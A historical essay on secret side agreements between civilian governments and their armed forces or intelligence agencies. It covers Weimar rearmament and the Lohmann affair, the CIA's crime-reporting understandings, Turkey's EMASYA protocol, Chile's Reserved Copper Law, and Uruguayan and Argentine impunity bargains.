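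The Social Democrats' newspaper, Vorwärts, reprinted the Guardian's first report on 5 December. The next day, its article *Die Militärkontrolle überlebt* (1926) answered a Communist complaint about the Reichstag's budget committee. On 1 December the Communists had demanded that Gessler come and answer questions on the military budget, and the other parties, including the Social Democrats, had blocked this. The article did not deny this, but said that leading Social Democrats were meeting Gessler, Stresemann and Chancellor Wilhelm Marx at the Foreign Office at that very hour, and that Gessler found this conversation much more unpleasant.

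Two days before the Guardian's report, the Social Democrats, who were about to expose the army, were still dealing with the matter in private. They also had a partisan reason to go public. The Communists insisted that the shipments were an invention, and the Social Democratic newspaper Vorwärts told Communist supporters, with evident pleasure, that if they rose in the name of Soviet Russia they might be shot with Russian bullets.

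On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, set out the allegations in the Reichstag, where he could not be prosecuted for what he said. The index to the official record, the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Registereintrag der stenographischen Reichstagsberichte*, lists the Junkers contracts, the illegal reserve and relations with Soviet Russia among his subjects. He accused Gessler of knowingly tolerating all of it and demanded his resignation. Nationalist deputies called Scheidemann a traitor and walked out. Most of this had already been published, but a deputy had now said it in parliament with the chancellor present to reply.

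Marx declined to answer in detail. According to *Secret Arming* (1926), a wire report in New Zealand's *Hawera Star*, he said the allegations concerned past events and had become public before the government could investigate. Joseph Wirth, a former chancellor, defended the policy of securing the Polish frontier and said most of the irregularities had come from it. A Communist speaker denied that the Reichswehr had any dealings with Russia.

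Scheidemann's speech led to a vote of no confidence, which the government lost on 17 December by 249 to 171. The Social Democrats won only because the Nationalists, who wanted seats in the next cabinet, voted with them, so the defeat was not simply a punishment for deceiving parliament. The Nationalists got their seats in January 1927. Marx returned as chancellor, and Gessler, whom Scheidemann had attacked, stayed at the defence ministry. The new coalition helped the army keep its secrets.

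### The Lohmann affair, August 1927

The navy's fund came to light through a film company that was losing money. Between 1924 and 1927 Lohmann gave Phoebus, Germany's third-largest film producer, more than $2.5 million, about two and a half times its capital. He required it to make patriotic films and hoped to use its foreign offices for spying.

Kurd Wenkel covered the film industry for the business pages of the Berliner Tageblatt, a liberal daily. He knew Phoebus was in trouble, and by mid-July 1927 he suspected it had official support. He then met Isenburg, a former director who had resigned in disgust the year before. Apparently out of spite, Isenburg told him about Lohmann, the government-guaranteed loans, and a woman friend of Lohmann's who drew a salary from Phoebus without working. Wenkel checked the story independently and published it on 8 and 9 August.

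Gessler and the navy's commander had both consented to the fund and, according to the CIA study, seem to have given Lohmann a free hand. The only auditor, whom Lohmann had picked, had no authority to question what the money was for. Lohmann told his superiors about only one of the five Phoebus grants, and got their signatures for it by falsely assuring them that another company would cover any loss. He guaranteed two further loans in the government's name without telling them. Because his superiors had agreed not to look closely, he could easily deceive them.

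Tracing money is a good way to investigate secret spending because the money usually passes through people who have no stake in the secret. Lohmann needed banks, suppliers and company directors. He moved most of the money through the Berliner Bankverein, a bank he had bought control of in 1925. Its remaining private shareholders were angry because his failed ventures, including a plan to take the British bacon market from the Danes, had cut the value of their shares. Any of them might have talked, as Isenburg did.

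But the payments did not show what the money was for, and Wenkel thought the navy was trying to strengthen the political right. He was right about the films but missed the submarines and aircraft. He also mentioned the Bankverein, and following that lead could have exposed most of Lohmann's work. Before anyone followed it, the government pressured the Tageblatt and silenced him. Two radical journals continued the story into October without finding much more, and Marx spoke to party leaders to make sure they kept quiet too.

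The government still had to ask the Reichstag for money to repay the guaranteed loans. Gessler submitted his resignation on 4 January 1928, according to the Archivportal-D catalogue entry *Kabinettsbildung*. The cabinet announced before the debate that he and the navy's commander would both go, which probably softened the criticism, though the commander stayed in office until September. Marx admitted that secret funds had gone into patriotic films, according to Papers Past's *German Ministry*, a report from Berlin dated 20 January. The report gives the total as £300,000, whereas the CIA study's figure for Phoebus would have been worth over £500,000. Ernst Schneller, a Communist deputy, correctly accused Lohmann of building submarines in Spain, but he added that Germany's former enemies were helping as part of a plot against the Soviet Union, and the serious press ignored him.

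Lohmann retired on a reduced pension. Investigators found that he had not taken public money for himself, and a court-martial might have revealed the treaty violations.

### Supervision from 1928

The cabinet responded by putting the secret spending under supervision. The CIA study describes a commission that had to approve every clandestine project and consisted of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national audit office. Bergien describes a committee of senior civil servants from several ministries that monitored payments. In both accounts, the money came from the regular budget from 1928, under headings that hid its purpose.

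Something similar happened to the army's reserve. On 26 April 1929 Severing, by then national interior minister, presented new guidelines to the cabinet, which adopted them. If the civilian and military ministries disagreed about a measure, the army had to drop it. Provincial officials gained a veto over appointments to the reserve. Outside the border region, the army had to declare every weapons store, and officials would no longer cover for undeclared ones.

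This was more civilian control than Gessler had ever exercised. Although the spending was still secret, the finance minister could now refuse money, and a single captain could no longer decide what the state paid for. The CIA study finds no further abuses like Lohmann's.

The Reichstag gained almost no oversight. Deputies approved the budget without being able to see what they were paying for, and illegal spending rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933, the year Hitler took power. Civilian officials also took on more of the army's work, such as listing men fit to serve, and the new rules allowed training on machine guns and artillery. When Severing, back at the Prussian ministry, sent out the instructions in December 1930, he told governors to brief their subordinates orally and lock the document away.

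The army did not always tell even insiders the truth. In November 1928, when the new guidelines were nearly ready for signature, its leadership told Prussia's interior minister that one branch of the reserve did not exist. Weeks later, a scandal over a group of Nazis training in Hesse showed that it did. The veto on appointments also worked only if officials were willing to use it. By 1931, according to a local police director, most of the border militia in Bülow's province were Nazis or stormtroopers, and the district officials had accepted this.

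Supervision therefore restored some control within the government but also made exposure less likely. The finance minister and the head of the audit office, who might once have objected to the spending, had now approved it and would share the blame if it came out. Paying through the budget also reduced the need for the private companies and banks that had led Wenkel to the story.

### The Weltbühne trial, 1931

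Journalists who kept investigating ran a greater risk than Scheidemann had. In 1929 Walter Kreiser, an aviation expert who had co-written one of the pacifist memoranda of 1926, described the army's secret development of an air force in an article for the weekly Die Weltbühne. Prosecutors charged Kreiser and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, with treason and betraying military secrets. In November 1931 a court sentenced each to eighteen months in prison.

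Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served nearly eight months before an amnesty released him, and later received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935. The courts could not have enforced promises by Gessler or the generals that broke the peace treaty, but they did punish people who told the public what the armed forces were doing. Deputies could still speak safely about it in the Reichstag, but they had to find out about it first.

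## Agreements known from their texts: the CIA, Turkey and Chile

Historians have had to reconstruct the German agreements mostly from accounts by participants and reporters. For some later agreements, the text or at least a detailed summary is available. These include the CIA's written understandings with the US Justice Department, a Turkish protocol on the use of troops and a Chilean law on copper revenue. Official inquiries and legislators did more than leaks to reveal their terms.

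### The 1954 understanding on crimes by CIA personnel

In February 1954 Lawrence Houston, the CIA's general counsel, took an investigation file to the Deputy Attorney General, William Rogers. Someone involved in a covert operation had almost certainly broken the laws on handling official funds, but Houston's office could not find a charge that could be prosecuted without revealing classified information in court. Rogers saw no purpose in the CIA referring such a case to the Justice Department, because he thought the agency was at least as well equipped as the department to judge whether a prosecution was possible. He asked the CIA to keep a clear record of each decision in its own files.

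Houston described the conversation in a memorandum to the CIA's director. On 1 March he sent Rogers a copy with a note asking him to return it if he had no objection. The House Committee on Government Operations printed both documents in 1979. These two documents, both written by Houston, make up the whole agreement.

Houston argued that the government cannot hold a criminal trial in secret or prosecute on only part of its evidence, and that even an investigation by outsiders would mean explaining the entire operation to them. The CIA's director had a legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods, and Houston thought this had to be balanced against the Justice Department's duty to enforce the law. He accepted that the CIA would refer any case that prosecutors might be able to bring, and would refer doubtful cases too.

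The risk that a trial would expose secrets was real. By the late 1970s officials used the word "graymail" for one form of it, in which a defence lawyer exploits that risk to get a case dropped. But prosecutors normally weigh the risks of a trial against its value. The understanding left that decision to the agency the suspect worked for, which used its own estimate of how much its secrets mattered. Nobody outside the agency could check the result, because the department never learned that there was a case.

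A few months after the understanding was reached, Congress passed a law that conflicted with it. The law required the head of every department and agency to report suspected crimes by government employees promptly to the Attorney General. Houston had told Rogers that he would formalize their arrangement only if new legislation or a particular case forced the issue. The new law appears to be such legislation, but Houston did not raise the matter again. He testified in 1975 that he had believed the CIA could follow the agreement indefinitely once the Justice Department had approved it.

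The law did allow the Attorney General to exempt whole classes of cases from reporting. The House committee considered the 1954 exchange too informal to count as such an exemption. It also read the provision as covering only who investigates a crime, so the department would still decide whether to prosecute.

Meanwhile, knowledge of the agreement was lost within the Justice Department, which became one of the overseers unaware of it despite having been a party to it. Rogers was Attorney General from 1957 to 1961, but he seems to have passed nothing on. The committee's staff questioned many of the attorneys general and senior prosecutors who had served since 1954, and none of them knew of the arrangement. In 1971 Attorney General John Mitchell reminded agency heads to report offences promptly, even doubtful ones, as Herbert Brownell had done in 1956.

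The CIA told Congress that it had considered 30 possible federal crimes by its personnel between 1954 and 1974. Twenty of these cases reached the Justice Department, though the CIA had referred only 14 of them. Two cases went to other agencies. In nine, the CIA decided by itself that prosecution was not feasible and told nobody. These figures add up to 31, so the agency either counted one case twice or made a mistake.

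The nine cases were three misuses of funds, two thefts, and one each of black marketeering, extortion, fraud and theft of services. By the time they came out, the statute of limitations appeared to have run out on at least five. The crimes were ordinary and averaged fewer than one every two years. If the figures are complete, the understanding mostly protected the agency from embarrassing trials of dishonest staff. But the CIA compiled the list from its own files, so any case the agency never wrote down would be missing.

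The most serious question about the understanding is whether it also covered crimes the CIA had ordered. Between 1953 and 1973 the agency illegally opened Americans' mail to and from foreign countries. James Wilderotter, a former Justice Department official, testified that the agreement covered authorised crimes such as this as well as embezzlement. Houston and his successor, John Warner, said that it covered only unauthorised ones. Houston's memorandum supports either reading, since it refers to criminal activities "involved in" covert operations. None of the 30 cases concerned the mail programme or the CIA's wiretaps. So if Wilderotter was right, the agency had not followed the procedure it had agreed with Rogers, which required it to record each decision not to refer a case.

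### How the understanding came out in 1975

The CIA itself disclosed the agreement. In December 1974 its director, William Colby, referred a case to the Justice Department about testimony that one of his predecessors, Richard Helms, had given to a Senate committee. While doing so, Colby told the acting Attorney General, Laurence Silberman, about the 1954 understanding. Silberman had never heard of it. Both men thought it improper and from then on treated it as no longer in force.

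The public learned of the agreement in 1975, after about 21 years. Colby testified about it to a House subcommittee. A presidential commission on the CIA's domestic activities, led by Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, also described it in its report. The commission concluded that the Justice Department had abdicated its duties, but found no evidence that the CIA had abused the power it gained. In July and August the House subcommittee held five days of hearings on the agreement and a related drug case.

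In the drug case, the CIA got much the same protection without using the agreement. In 1973 customs officers found 25 kilos of raw opium on its way to Chicago and traced it to Puttaporn Khramkhruan, a Thai who worked for the CIA. After a grand jury indicted him, he indicated that his defence would include the claim that the CIA had known about his smuggling. Shortly before the trial, a CIA lawyer told the prosecutors that the agency would neither let a judge see its documents nor supply a witness to rebut the claim. The Justice Department dropped the indictment without looking at the documents. An agency that controls the evidence can often stop a prosecution even after prosecutors hear of the crime, so ending the 1954 agreement removed only one of the obstacles to prosecution.

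Replacing the agreement took several years. An internal CIA regulation of November 1975 required reports to the Attorney General and ruled out any prosecuting role for the agency. In January 1978 the CIA's director signed a memorandum of understanding on referrals. The House subcommittee noticed that the memorandum let the CIA vary the form of its reports and let the director refer matters to the Attorney General orally. Since an unwritten referral would be as hard to trace as no referral, the subcommittee had both provisions changed.

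### The 1982 memorandum and drug trafficking

Under the reporting rules, the CIA had to report any federal crime by an employee, but only crimes on a set list when anyone else committed them. President Jimmy Carter's executive order of January 1978 counted anyone "acting for" the agency as an employee, including paid informants and contractors. The Attorney General's list of August 1979 left out drug trafficking by non-employees. This made little difference at first, because most of the traffickers the CIA worked with would have counted as employees.

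President Ronald Reagan replaced Carter's order in December 1981. The new order kept the broad definition but required the Attorney General and the head of each intelligence agency to agree on reporting procedures. Attorney General William French Smith signed the CIA's procedures on 11 February 1982, and William Casey, the CIA's director, signed on 2 March. The procedures left the list of crimes almost unchanged but narrowed the definition of an employee. People who acted for the CIA without being employed by it or assigned to it now fell into the second group, to which the list applied, and the list did not include drug offences.

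| Rules | Does a paid informant count as an employee? | Are drug offences on the list for non-employees? | Must the CIA report an informant's drug trafficking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 guidelines | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1982 memorandum | No | No | No, though its general counsel may choose to |
| 1995 memorandum | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The CIA's inspector general traced this sequence in 1998, in findings headed *What were CIA's legal and regulatory responsibilities during the Contra program*. The Contras were rebels whom the United States backed against Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government in the 1980s, and some people around them were accused of smuggling cocaine. The memorandum was supposed to carry out Reagan's order, but it exempted people whom the published order counted as employees. Anyone who read only the order would have misjudged what the CIA had to report.

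Someone had asked whether drug offences should go on the list, and Smith addressed the question in a letter to Casey on the day he signed. He thought a formal requirement unnecessary because other laws and orders already provided for help with drug enforcement and because of the CIA's "fine cooperation" with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The inspector general reviewed the provisions Smith cited and found that none created a duty to report drug crimes. Casey's reply, quoted in Mother Jones' *Tainted Deal* (1998), praised the procedures for balancing law enforcement against the protection of sources and methods. Houston had justified the 1954 understanding in almost the same terms.

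The people who negotiated the memorandum later disagreed about whether the gap was deliberate. A. R. Cinquegrana of the Justice Department called it an oversight. He remembered a last-minute call from Bernard Makowka, a CIA lawyer, pointing out that drugs were missing. The draft had already cleared the department, so Cinquegrana wrote the letter for Smith to avoid reopening the talks. Makowka did not remember the call and said the two sides had discussed drugs thoroughly and agreed that the CIA would report only serious violations. Edmund Cohen, another CIA lawyer, thought someone at the department had forgotten about drugs and written the letter to protect himself.

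The narrower definition, at least, was deliberate. The CIA lawyer who wrote the first draft said that Cohen had told him to narrow it to separate staff, whom the agency controlled closely, from informants, whom it did not. The lawyer did not know whether the Justice Department understood the reason. The distinction is reasonable for an employer to make, and Cinquegrana also thought the CIA's informants resembled those of the police. But most of the exemption came from the change of definition, and an outside reader could not have told from the new wording that it had anything to do with drugs.

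Cohen also recalled an earlier agreement, under Carter's order, that the CIA would not necessarily have to report crimes involving classified information. If he was right, the 1954 understanding had continued in substance after it officially ended. But this is one lawyer's recollection, and it conflicts with the written rules of the time.

### Whether the CIA used the 1982 exemption

The CIA's staff knew about the exemption. In a 1985 cable about training, the agency told its Latin American stations that they did not have to report drug violations, but that its policy was to report "strategic narcotics movements". However, many officers told the inspector general that they would have reported any trafficking they came across, and John McMahon, Casey's deputy for much of the period, believed they had to. In January 1988 the CIA's general counsel reported a possible drug offence by Adolfo Chamorro,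 who was linked to the Contras, but noted that the rules did not require the report.

A count of unreported cases exists for 1954 to 1974, but the inspector general's findings on the memorandum include none, and one would probably be impossible to produce. Officers had no duty to record a crime they did not have to report, and several said they were not looking for drugs. One former station chief said Casey had made it clear that the agency would work with certain rebels despite damaging information about them. The exemption may therefore have affected what officers tried to find out more than what they reported. Cohen doubted that reporting mattered, because in his experience the Justice Department never acted on what it received.

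The memorandum became public 16 years after Smith signed it. Newspaper allegations in 1996 about the Contras and cocaine led the inspector general to investigate. In May 1998 Representative Maxine Waters entered the memorandum and the letters into the record during the House debate on the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999* (1998). She said that the exemption had let some of the world's biggest drug lords operate without fear that the CIA would have to report them. The exemption did remove the duty to report, but that does not show that any particular trafficker escaped because of it. The inspector general's report, *Allegations of Connections Between CIA and the Contras*, then reproduced the memorandum as an exhibit.

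By then the exemption was no longer in force. In August 1995 the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies had signed a new memorandum that counted informants as employees and added drug trafficking to the list of crimes to be reported for everyone else. A released text, *Memo of Understanding Reporting of Information Concerning Federal Crimes*, which appears to be the 1995 version, still exempts some kinds of information under stated conditions. Congress and the public learned about the gap nearly three years after officials had closed it.

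### Turkey's EMASYA protocol

On 7 July 1997 the Turkish General Staff and the Interior Ministry signed a protocol on security and public order, known by its Turkish abbreviation, EMASYA. Days earlier the Islamist-led government of Necmettin Erbakan had collapsed under pressure from the army, which saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic. So when the ministry agreed to the protocol, civilians had just seen what could happen to a government that displeased the generals.

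Formally, the protocol's 27 articles only explained how to apply an existing provision of Turkey's Provincial Administration Law. The provision allows the governor of a province, a civilian, to call in troops when the police cannot cope. According to a 2009 study by the Turkish research foundation TESEV, quoted in Bianet's *EMASYA Protocol Abrogated*, the army could intervene without the governor's permission when it thought this necessary. Police special units, village guards and the gendarmerie, a militarised rural police force, came under army command in such operations. Security centres at the garrisons also gave the army access to intelligence that civilian agencies collected.

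TESEV's summary is not entirely consistent. It describes units joining the army's command with the governor's approval, but also says the army could act without that approval. Perhaps the protocol normally required approval but made an exception for emergencies. That exception would still have reversed the law, because the army would decide when an emergency existed. TESEV said the army's command over public order was permanent in the south-east, where the state was fighting Kurdish insurgents.

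*The Missing Piece of the Puzzle* (Genç Yılmaz, 2023) connects the protocol to a change in how the Turkish army saw its job. The army was specialising in internal threats, mainly Kurdish separatism and what it called reactionary Islam, and the protocol gave it a policing role to match. Researchers had paid much more attention to coups and to the National Security Council, through which generals advised governments more openly.

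A parliamentary inquiry exposed the protocol after almost nine years. In November 2005 a bomb in a bookshop in Şemdinli, a town in the south-east, killed one person, and suspicion fell on two non-commissioned officers and an informant. Parliament set up a commission to investigate the bombing, not the rules on deploying troops, but its draft report revealed in March 2006 that the protocol existed.

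There is less evidence that the army relied on the protocol than there is of its terms. The National's *Turkish army surrenders right to rule the street* reports that soldiers appeared on the streets of Istanbul in 2003 after bomb attacks had killed more than 60 people, and that politicians said they had not asked for them. It also mentions media reports that the protocol was used to justify the Şemdinli bombing. The Istanbul deployment fits the terms closely. The claim about Şemdinli is much weaker, since nothing in TESEV's summary authorises covert attacks, and an officer planning one would have had little need for a rule about public order.

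The protocol stayed in force for nearly four years after its exposure, despite criticism from the European Union, which Turkey hoped to join. By early 2010 the army's position had weakened. The press was reporting many alleged coup plots, including one called "Sledgehammer", and respect for the army stood at 63 per cent in one poll, compared with a traditional level of about 90. (The Sledgehammer case later collapsed over forged digital evidence, but by then it had already damaged the army politically.) On 31 January Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said on television that there would be no EMASYA protocol. On 4 February Lieutenant General Mehmet Eröz and the Interior Ministry's undersecretary, Osman Güneş, signed its cancellation.

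Nothing replaced the protocol after its cancellation. The interior minister, Beşir Atalay, said that the Provincial Administration Law was detailed enough, and the chief of the general staff, İlker Başbuğ, agreed that troops would act only at a governor's request. If both men were right about the law, the protocol's main effect had been to override it. Taşpınar (2010) pointed out in *Turkey's Difficult Democratization* that other regulations still gave the army grounds to intervene in politics. Erdoğan's party later moved to restore similar powers, according to a news report reposted on a University of Plymouth blog.

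Turkey is included among the documented cases with some reservations, because the terms given here come from TESEV's summary, not the protocol itself. The blog Turkish Politics in Action (2010) described the 27 articles in the same words as TESEV, so it does not independently confirm the summary. TESEV regarded the protocol as an instrument of military domination and had little reason to dwell on any safeguards in it.

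### Chile's Reserved Copper Law

Chile's arrangement was Law 13,196, a secret statute that Congress passed in 1958, at the end of Carlos Ibáñez's presidency. Earlier that year the Argentine navy had destroyed a Chilean lighthouse on Snipe, a disputed islet in the far south, and the Chilean government wanted money for weapons without telling its neighbours what it was buying. At first the money came from taxes on the large copper mines, which American companies owned. The state took over the mines in 1971, and after the 1973 coup General Augusto Pinochet's military government rewrote the law more than once.

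In its later form, the law gave the armed forces ten per cent of the foreign currency that Codelco, the state copper company, earned from exports. The army, navy and air force received equal shares and could spend them only on equipment. The law also set a minimum, which from 1987 was $180 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and the treasury had to make up any shortfall. Because the payment was a share of sales, not profits, Codelco owed it even in years when it lost money. The funds went into secret accounts, and officials authorised purchases by unpublished decree.

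Congress therefore did not vote on this money each year, though it did vote on the army's ordinary budget. The law does not fit neatly into the definition of a side agreement, because an earlier Congress had approved the original version. But the military government made the later changes after closing Congress, and the deputies who took office in 1990 inherited a fund whose rules neither they nor their voters had approved. Chileans knew about the ten per cent but could not track how it was spent.

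The elected governments after 1990 had several reasons to leave the law alone. For the first eight years Pinochet still commanded the army, and his own constitution prevented presidents from dismissing him. In 1993 soldiers in combat gear gathered near the presidential palace after a newspaper reported that a court was looking again at army payments to his son. The constitution also provided for appointed senators, some of them former commanders, who helped the right block reforms until 2006. A president who tried to take away the army's copper money would probably have lost the vote and provoked the officers.

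These obstacles had largely gone by 2006, but the law lasted another 13 years, so fear of the army cannot be the whole explanation. The fund also suited civilian politicians, because it paid for fighter aircraft and frigates without an annual debate over whether to spend the money on schools and hospitals instead. Ministers had to approve major purchases, so they had some control over the money even though Congress did not. When copper prices rose in the 2000s, the payments passed $1 billion a year, and governments held back part of this as a reserve. Repeal would have forced them to decide openly how much to spend on defence. President Michelle Bachelet proposed it in 2009 and President Sebastián Piñera in 2011, but Congress passed neither bill at the time.

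A fraud helped to end the secrecy. In 2015 the magazine The Clinic reported that army personnel and suppliers had used false invoices to steal money from the copper fund. Secrecy had protected thieves inside the army, which made it harder to argue that it protected only military plans. Law 20,977 of December 2016 lifted the secrecy and let Chileans read the copper law 58 years after its enactment, although the payments continued.

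Law 21,174 of September 2019 repealed the arrangement and created a multi-year fund for military equipment, drawn from the public budget, and a separate reserve for emergencies. Codelco's ten per cent goes to the treasury during a long transition and then tapers off. The armed forces kept secure long-term funding, which they needed because ships and aircraft take years to deliver, but lost their automatic claim on copper sales.

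### What the texts settle and what they leave open

The text of an agreement can reveal errors in even careful reporting. In 1975 Time reported that the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had apparently made the 1954 deal with Rogers. Houston's memorandum shows that Houston negotiated it and reported to Dulles afterwards. Exact wording matters even more in the 1982 memorandum, where the exemption depended on leaving out people "acting for" the agency. Fifteen years later its negotiators could not agree on why drugs were missing from the list, and nobody could have worked out the rule from their memories alone.

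Some texts are little more than written testimony. Houston's memorandum, like Groener's account, gives one side of a conversation, and nobody has produced a version by Rogers. It is still better evidence than Groener's account because Houston wrote it within a week of the conversation, had no reputation to defend, and sent it to the one person who could contradict it.

A written agreement may also be incomplete. If Makowka was right that the two sides had agreed in conversation to report serious drug cases, the memorandum makes the exemption look wider than it was. The CIA put the memorandum into its internal regulations in 1987 but left out Smith's letter. Gary Chase, who handled the agency's crime reports to the Justice Department from 1986 to 1989, said he had not seen the letter before 1997. Working from the text alone, he had concluded that the CIA had no obligation to report drug trafficking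 by non-employees.

None of the four texts shows how often it was used. Other records are needed for that, and their quality depends on what the agreement allowed. Codelco made payments under Chile's law every year, which proves that the law was in constant use. The 1954 understanding required the CIA to keep a file on each case it withheld, so Congress could obtain a figure of nine. The 1982 memorandum removed the need to report a crime, and the Turkish protocol removed the need to request troops, so an inquiry may have no reports or requests to count.

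## Agreements inferred from later conduct: Uruguay and Argentina

Sometimes an alleged side agreement has no text, and the officials said to have made it deny that it existed. Researchers then have to infer whether it existed from what each side did later. That conduct is evidence of a bargain only if it would have been unlikely without one.

Uruguay and Argentina had just left military rule in the mid-1980s, and in both countries officers refused to answer court summonses over kidnapping, torture and murder. In December 1986 Uruguay's parliament passed a law that ended most of the prosecutions, and Argentina's did the same in June 1987. Critics in each country said civilian leaders had promised this to the army in private.

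### The Naval Club talks of 1984

The armed forces had dominated Uruguay since a coup in 1973. On 3 August 1984, after meetings at the Naval Club, they agreed with several parties on a return to elected government. *Naval Club, Pact of the*, an encyclopedia entry, lists the Colorado Party and the left-wing coalition Frente Amplio among the participants. The Unión Cívica, a small Catholic party, also took part. The National Party stayed away, mainly because the military had jailed its leader, Wilson Ferreira Aldunate, when he came home in June.

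The public terms confirmed elections for November 1984, though Ferreira and some others could not stand. Frente Amplio (1984) explained the most disputed points to its members in a bulletin. The National Security Council would become an advisory body of five civilians and three officers and would meet only when the president called it. Other points concerned military trials of civilians, the state of insurrection and the appointment of commanders. *El silencio fue casi una virtud* (Ruiz, 2013) reports that the talks left no written record and that the participants said everything they discussed had gone into a published decree, Institutional Act 19. None mentioned a term about trials of officers for torture or disappearances.

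The army cared a great deal about such trials. *Continuidad de viejas prácticas* (Blixen, Núñez and colleagues, 2021) draws on military intelligence files that a defence minister had seized in 2007. In a memorandum of March 1984, intelligence analysts called "no revisionism", meaning that no court should re-examine what officers had done, an irreducible aim of the armed forces. They wanted political leaders to hear this clearly before any deal. According to a February report, Enrique Tarigo, a Colorado leader, had told the press that he did not favour revisionism either. Each side could therefore have known the other's position before the talks without anyone mentioning it there.

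General Hugo Medina, the army's commander, was leaving the last session when reporters asked him whether the armed forces would accept any revisionism. He told them to wait and see. He said the army would accept justice for men who had been dishonest or had acted on their own account, but would fully back those who had followed orders. Reporters also asked whether officers would accept trial in civilian courts, and he said yes.

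### The summonses and the law of December 1986

For some time the civilian parties acted as if they had made no promises. In a joint programme in 1984 they described impunity as a grave danger to human rights. In February 1985 the Colorado president-elect, Julio María Sanguinetti, said that ordinary courts would try the officers involved. The following month parliament passed an amnesty for political prisoners that expressly excluded soldiers and police who had tortured people or made them disappear.

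Victims and relatives went to court, and Ruiz puts the number of complaints at more than 700. In August 1985 a judge ordered the police to arrest two officers, José Gavazzo and Manuel Cordero. The police replied that they had passed the order to the interior minister because the men were soldiers. Sanguinetti hoped that the Supreme Court would send the cases to military courts, but in November 1986 it ruled in favor of the civilian courts.

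On 17 December Medina told reporters that he was keeping the officers' summonses in a safe at army headquarters and would never process them. He said the army believed there was "an existing commitment" that those who had made it must honour, but he did not name them. Gavazzo was due in court on 22 December. That morning Sanguinetti signed into law a National Party bill that both chambers had rushed through.

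IMPO's *Ley de Caducidad de la Pretensión Punitiva del Estado* (1986), the official text, declares that the state's power to punish has expired for crimes that soldiers and police committed before March 1985, either for political motives or while carrying out their duties and orders. A judge who received such a case had to ask the government whether the law applied, and close the case if the government said it did. The law did not cover crimes committed for financial gain or cases in which a court had already indicted someone.

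Article 1 presents all this as a consequence of "the logic of the events" that arose from the agreement of August 1984 between political parties and the armed forces. Statutes rarely cite a bargain that most of the alleged parties deny. But the senators who drafted the law had not been at the Naval Club, and their party had recently taken the opposite position. *Impunidad. Y se todos los cuentos* (Araujo and Chury Iribarne, 1989) quotes Ferreira asking on 2 October 1986 for justice without vengeance. It also quotes Carlos Rodríguez Labruna, who voted for the law in December, as saying in September that justice and dignity both ruled out an amnesty.

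National Party senators said Sanguinetti had changed their minds on 1 December, when he discussed the Naval Club with party leaders and commanders. They also had partisan reasons to change. Senator Guillermo García Costa openly wanted the Colorados to decide which officers would escape trial and to take the blame for it. According to Ruiz, Ferreira hoped the army would accept him as a presidential candidate in 1989 if he helped solve the crisis. Colorado senators wanted the law enough to vote for wording that blamed their own party, and one said they would swallow all the toads and snakes necessary. The article is therefore poor evidence of what anyone said in August 1984, though it does show what could win a majority in December 1986.

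### The negotiators' accounts

The Senate debate and the days around it produced a set of accounts that cannot all be right.

| Speaker | Role in the talks | What the talks settled about trials | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Medina | Army negotiator | There was a commitment, since "nobody gives everything in exchange for nothing" | It excused his refusal to deliver the summonses |
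| President Sanguinetti | Leader of a participating party | No clause, express or tacit, but the logic of events implied that neither side would hold the other to account | He wanted the trials to end, and had said the opposite in 1985 |
| Vice President Tarigo | Colorado negotiator | Nothing, because nobody raised the subject | He was defending his own omission |
| Unión Cívica | Participant | Nothing beyond elections and the handover of power | One of its leaders was now defence minister |
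| Senator Reinaldo Gargano, for Frente Amplio | His party took part | Nothing that implied an end to trials | Agreeing would have made his party responsible for impunity |
| National Party majority | Absent | Impunity, which most of its senators thought the participants had conceded by omission | It gained by blaming its rivals |

Tarigo's account is the most useful because he conceded points that hurt his case. He thought the officers had tried and failed to protect themselves by widening the jurisdiction of military courts. He admitted that raising human rights would probably have ended the talks. He also accepted that the armed forces left the talks believing that neither side would demand accountability from the other. So the civilians may have known what the officers expected and avoided correcting them. According to Blixen and colleagues, leaders of Frente Amplio and the Unión Cívica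 also acknowledged that the issue had been in the background.

Gargano had a strong argument that no promise was made. If the parties had understood in August 1984 that there would be no trials, he said, they should not have signed the joint programme or excluded officers from the 1985 amnesty. This argument is more convincing for Frente Amplio, which voted against the 1986 law, than for Sanguinetti. Unless Sanguinetti had changed his mind, he had misled either the officers about what silence meant or the public about the courts.

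Two National Party senators, Uruguay Tourné and Juan Martín Posadas, rejected their own party's explanation after hearing Tarigo. They concluded that the armed forces would have defied the courts with or without a pact, and voted against the law. Medina may also have had a more personal motive for holding back the summonses, independent of anything he had been promised. Twenty years later the newspaper La República reported that Gavazzo had demanded a written order to stay away from court, and threatened that without one he would appear and tell everything he knew about his superiors.

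It seems likely that the officers and the Colorado leaders had a tacit understanding without an explicit promise. Voters kept the law in a 1989 referendum, by 55 per cent to 41, and an attempt to annul it in 2009 narrowly failed. *Ley Nº 18.831* (Poder Legislativo, 2011) restored the state's power to prosecute.

### The Easter mutiny of 1987

Argentina's military government, in power from 1976 to 1983, kidnapped and killed thousands of people. Raúl Alfonsín won the presidency in October 1983 after promising trials, and in 1985 a civilian court convicted several former junta members. In December 1986 Alfonsín's government tried to limit further cases with the Full Stop law, which allowed only 60 more days for bringing charges. *Obediencia Debida, promesa cumplida* (Rubenstein, 2011) reports that the government expected about 40 new defendants at most. But judges worked through their summer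 holiday and charged several hundred people.

One of them was Major Ernesto Barreiro, whom prosecutors accused of crimes at La Perla, a secret prison in Córdoba. On 15 April 1987 he took refuge in a barracks instead of appearing in court. Lieutenant Colonel Aldo Rico then occupied the infantry school at Campo de Mayo, a large base outside Buenos Aires. *Argentina's Mutineers Surrender to President* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) put the number of rebels there at 50 to 150. They wanted an end to the trials and a new army chief of staff. The newspaper's sources said that loyal units were willing to surround the rebels but not to attack them.

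On 16 April 1987, Alfonsín told Congress that there was nothing to negotiate (Alfonsín, 1987, *Discurso ante el Congreso con motivo del levantamiento militar de Semana Santa*). Three days later, on Easter Sunday, he flew to the base by helicopter and met Rico in private. He then told a huge crowd that the mutineers had given up and would face the courts (Alfonsín, 1987, *Discurso de Raúl Alfonsín en plaza de Mayo*). But Rico told local reporters, "We reached an agreement with the president as commander in chief."

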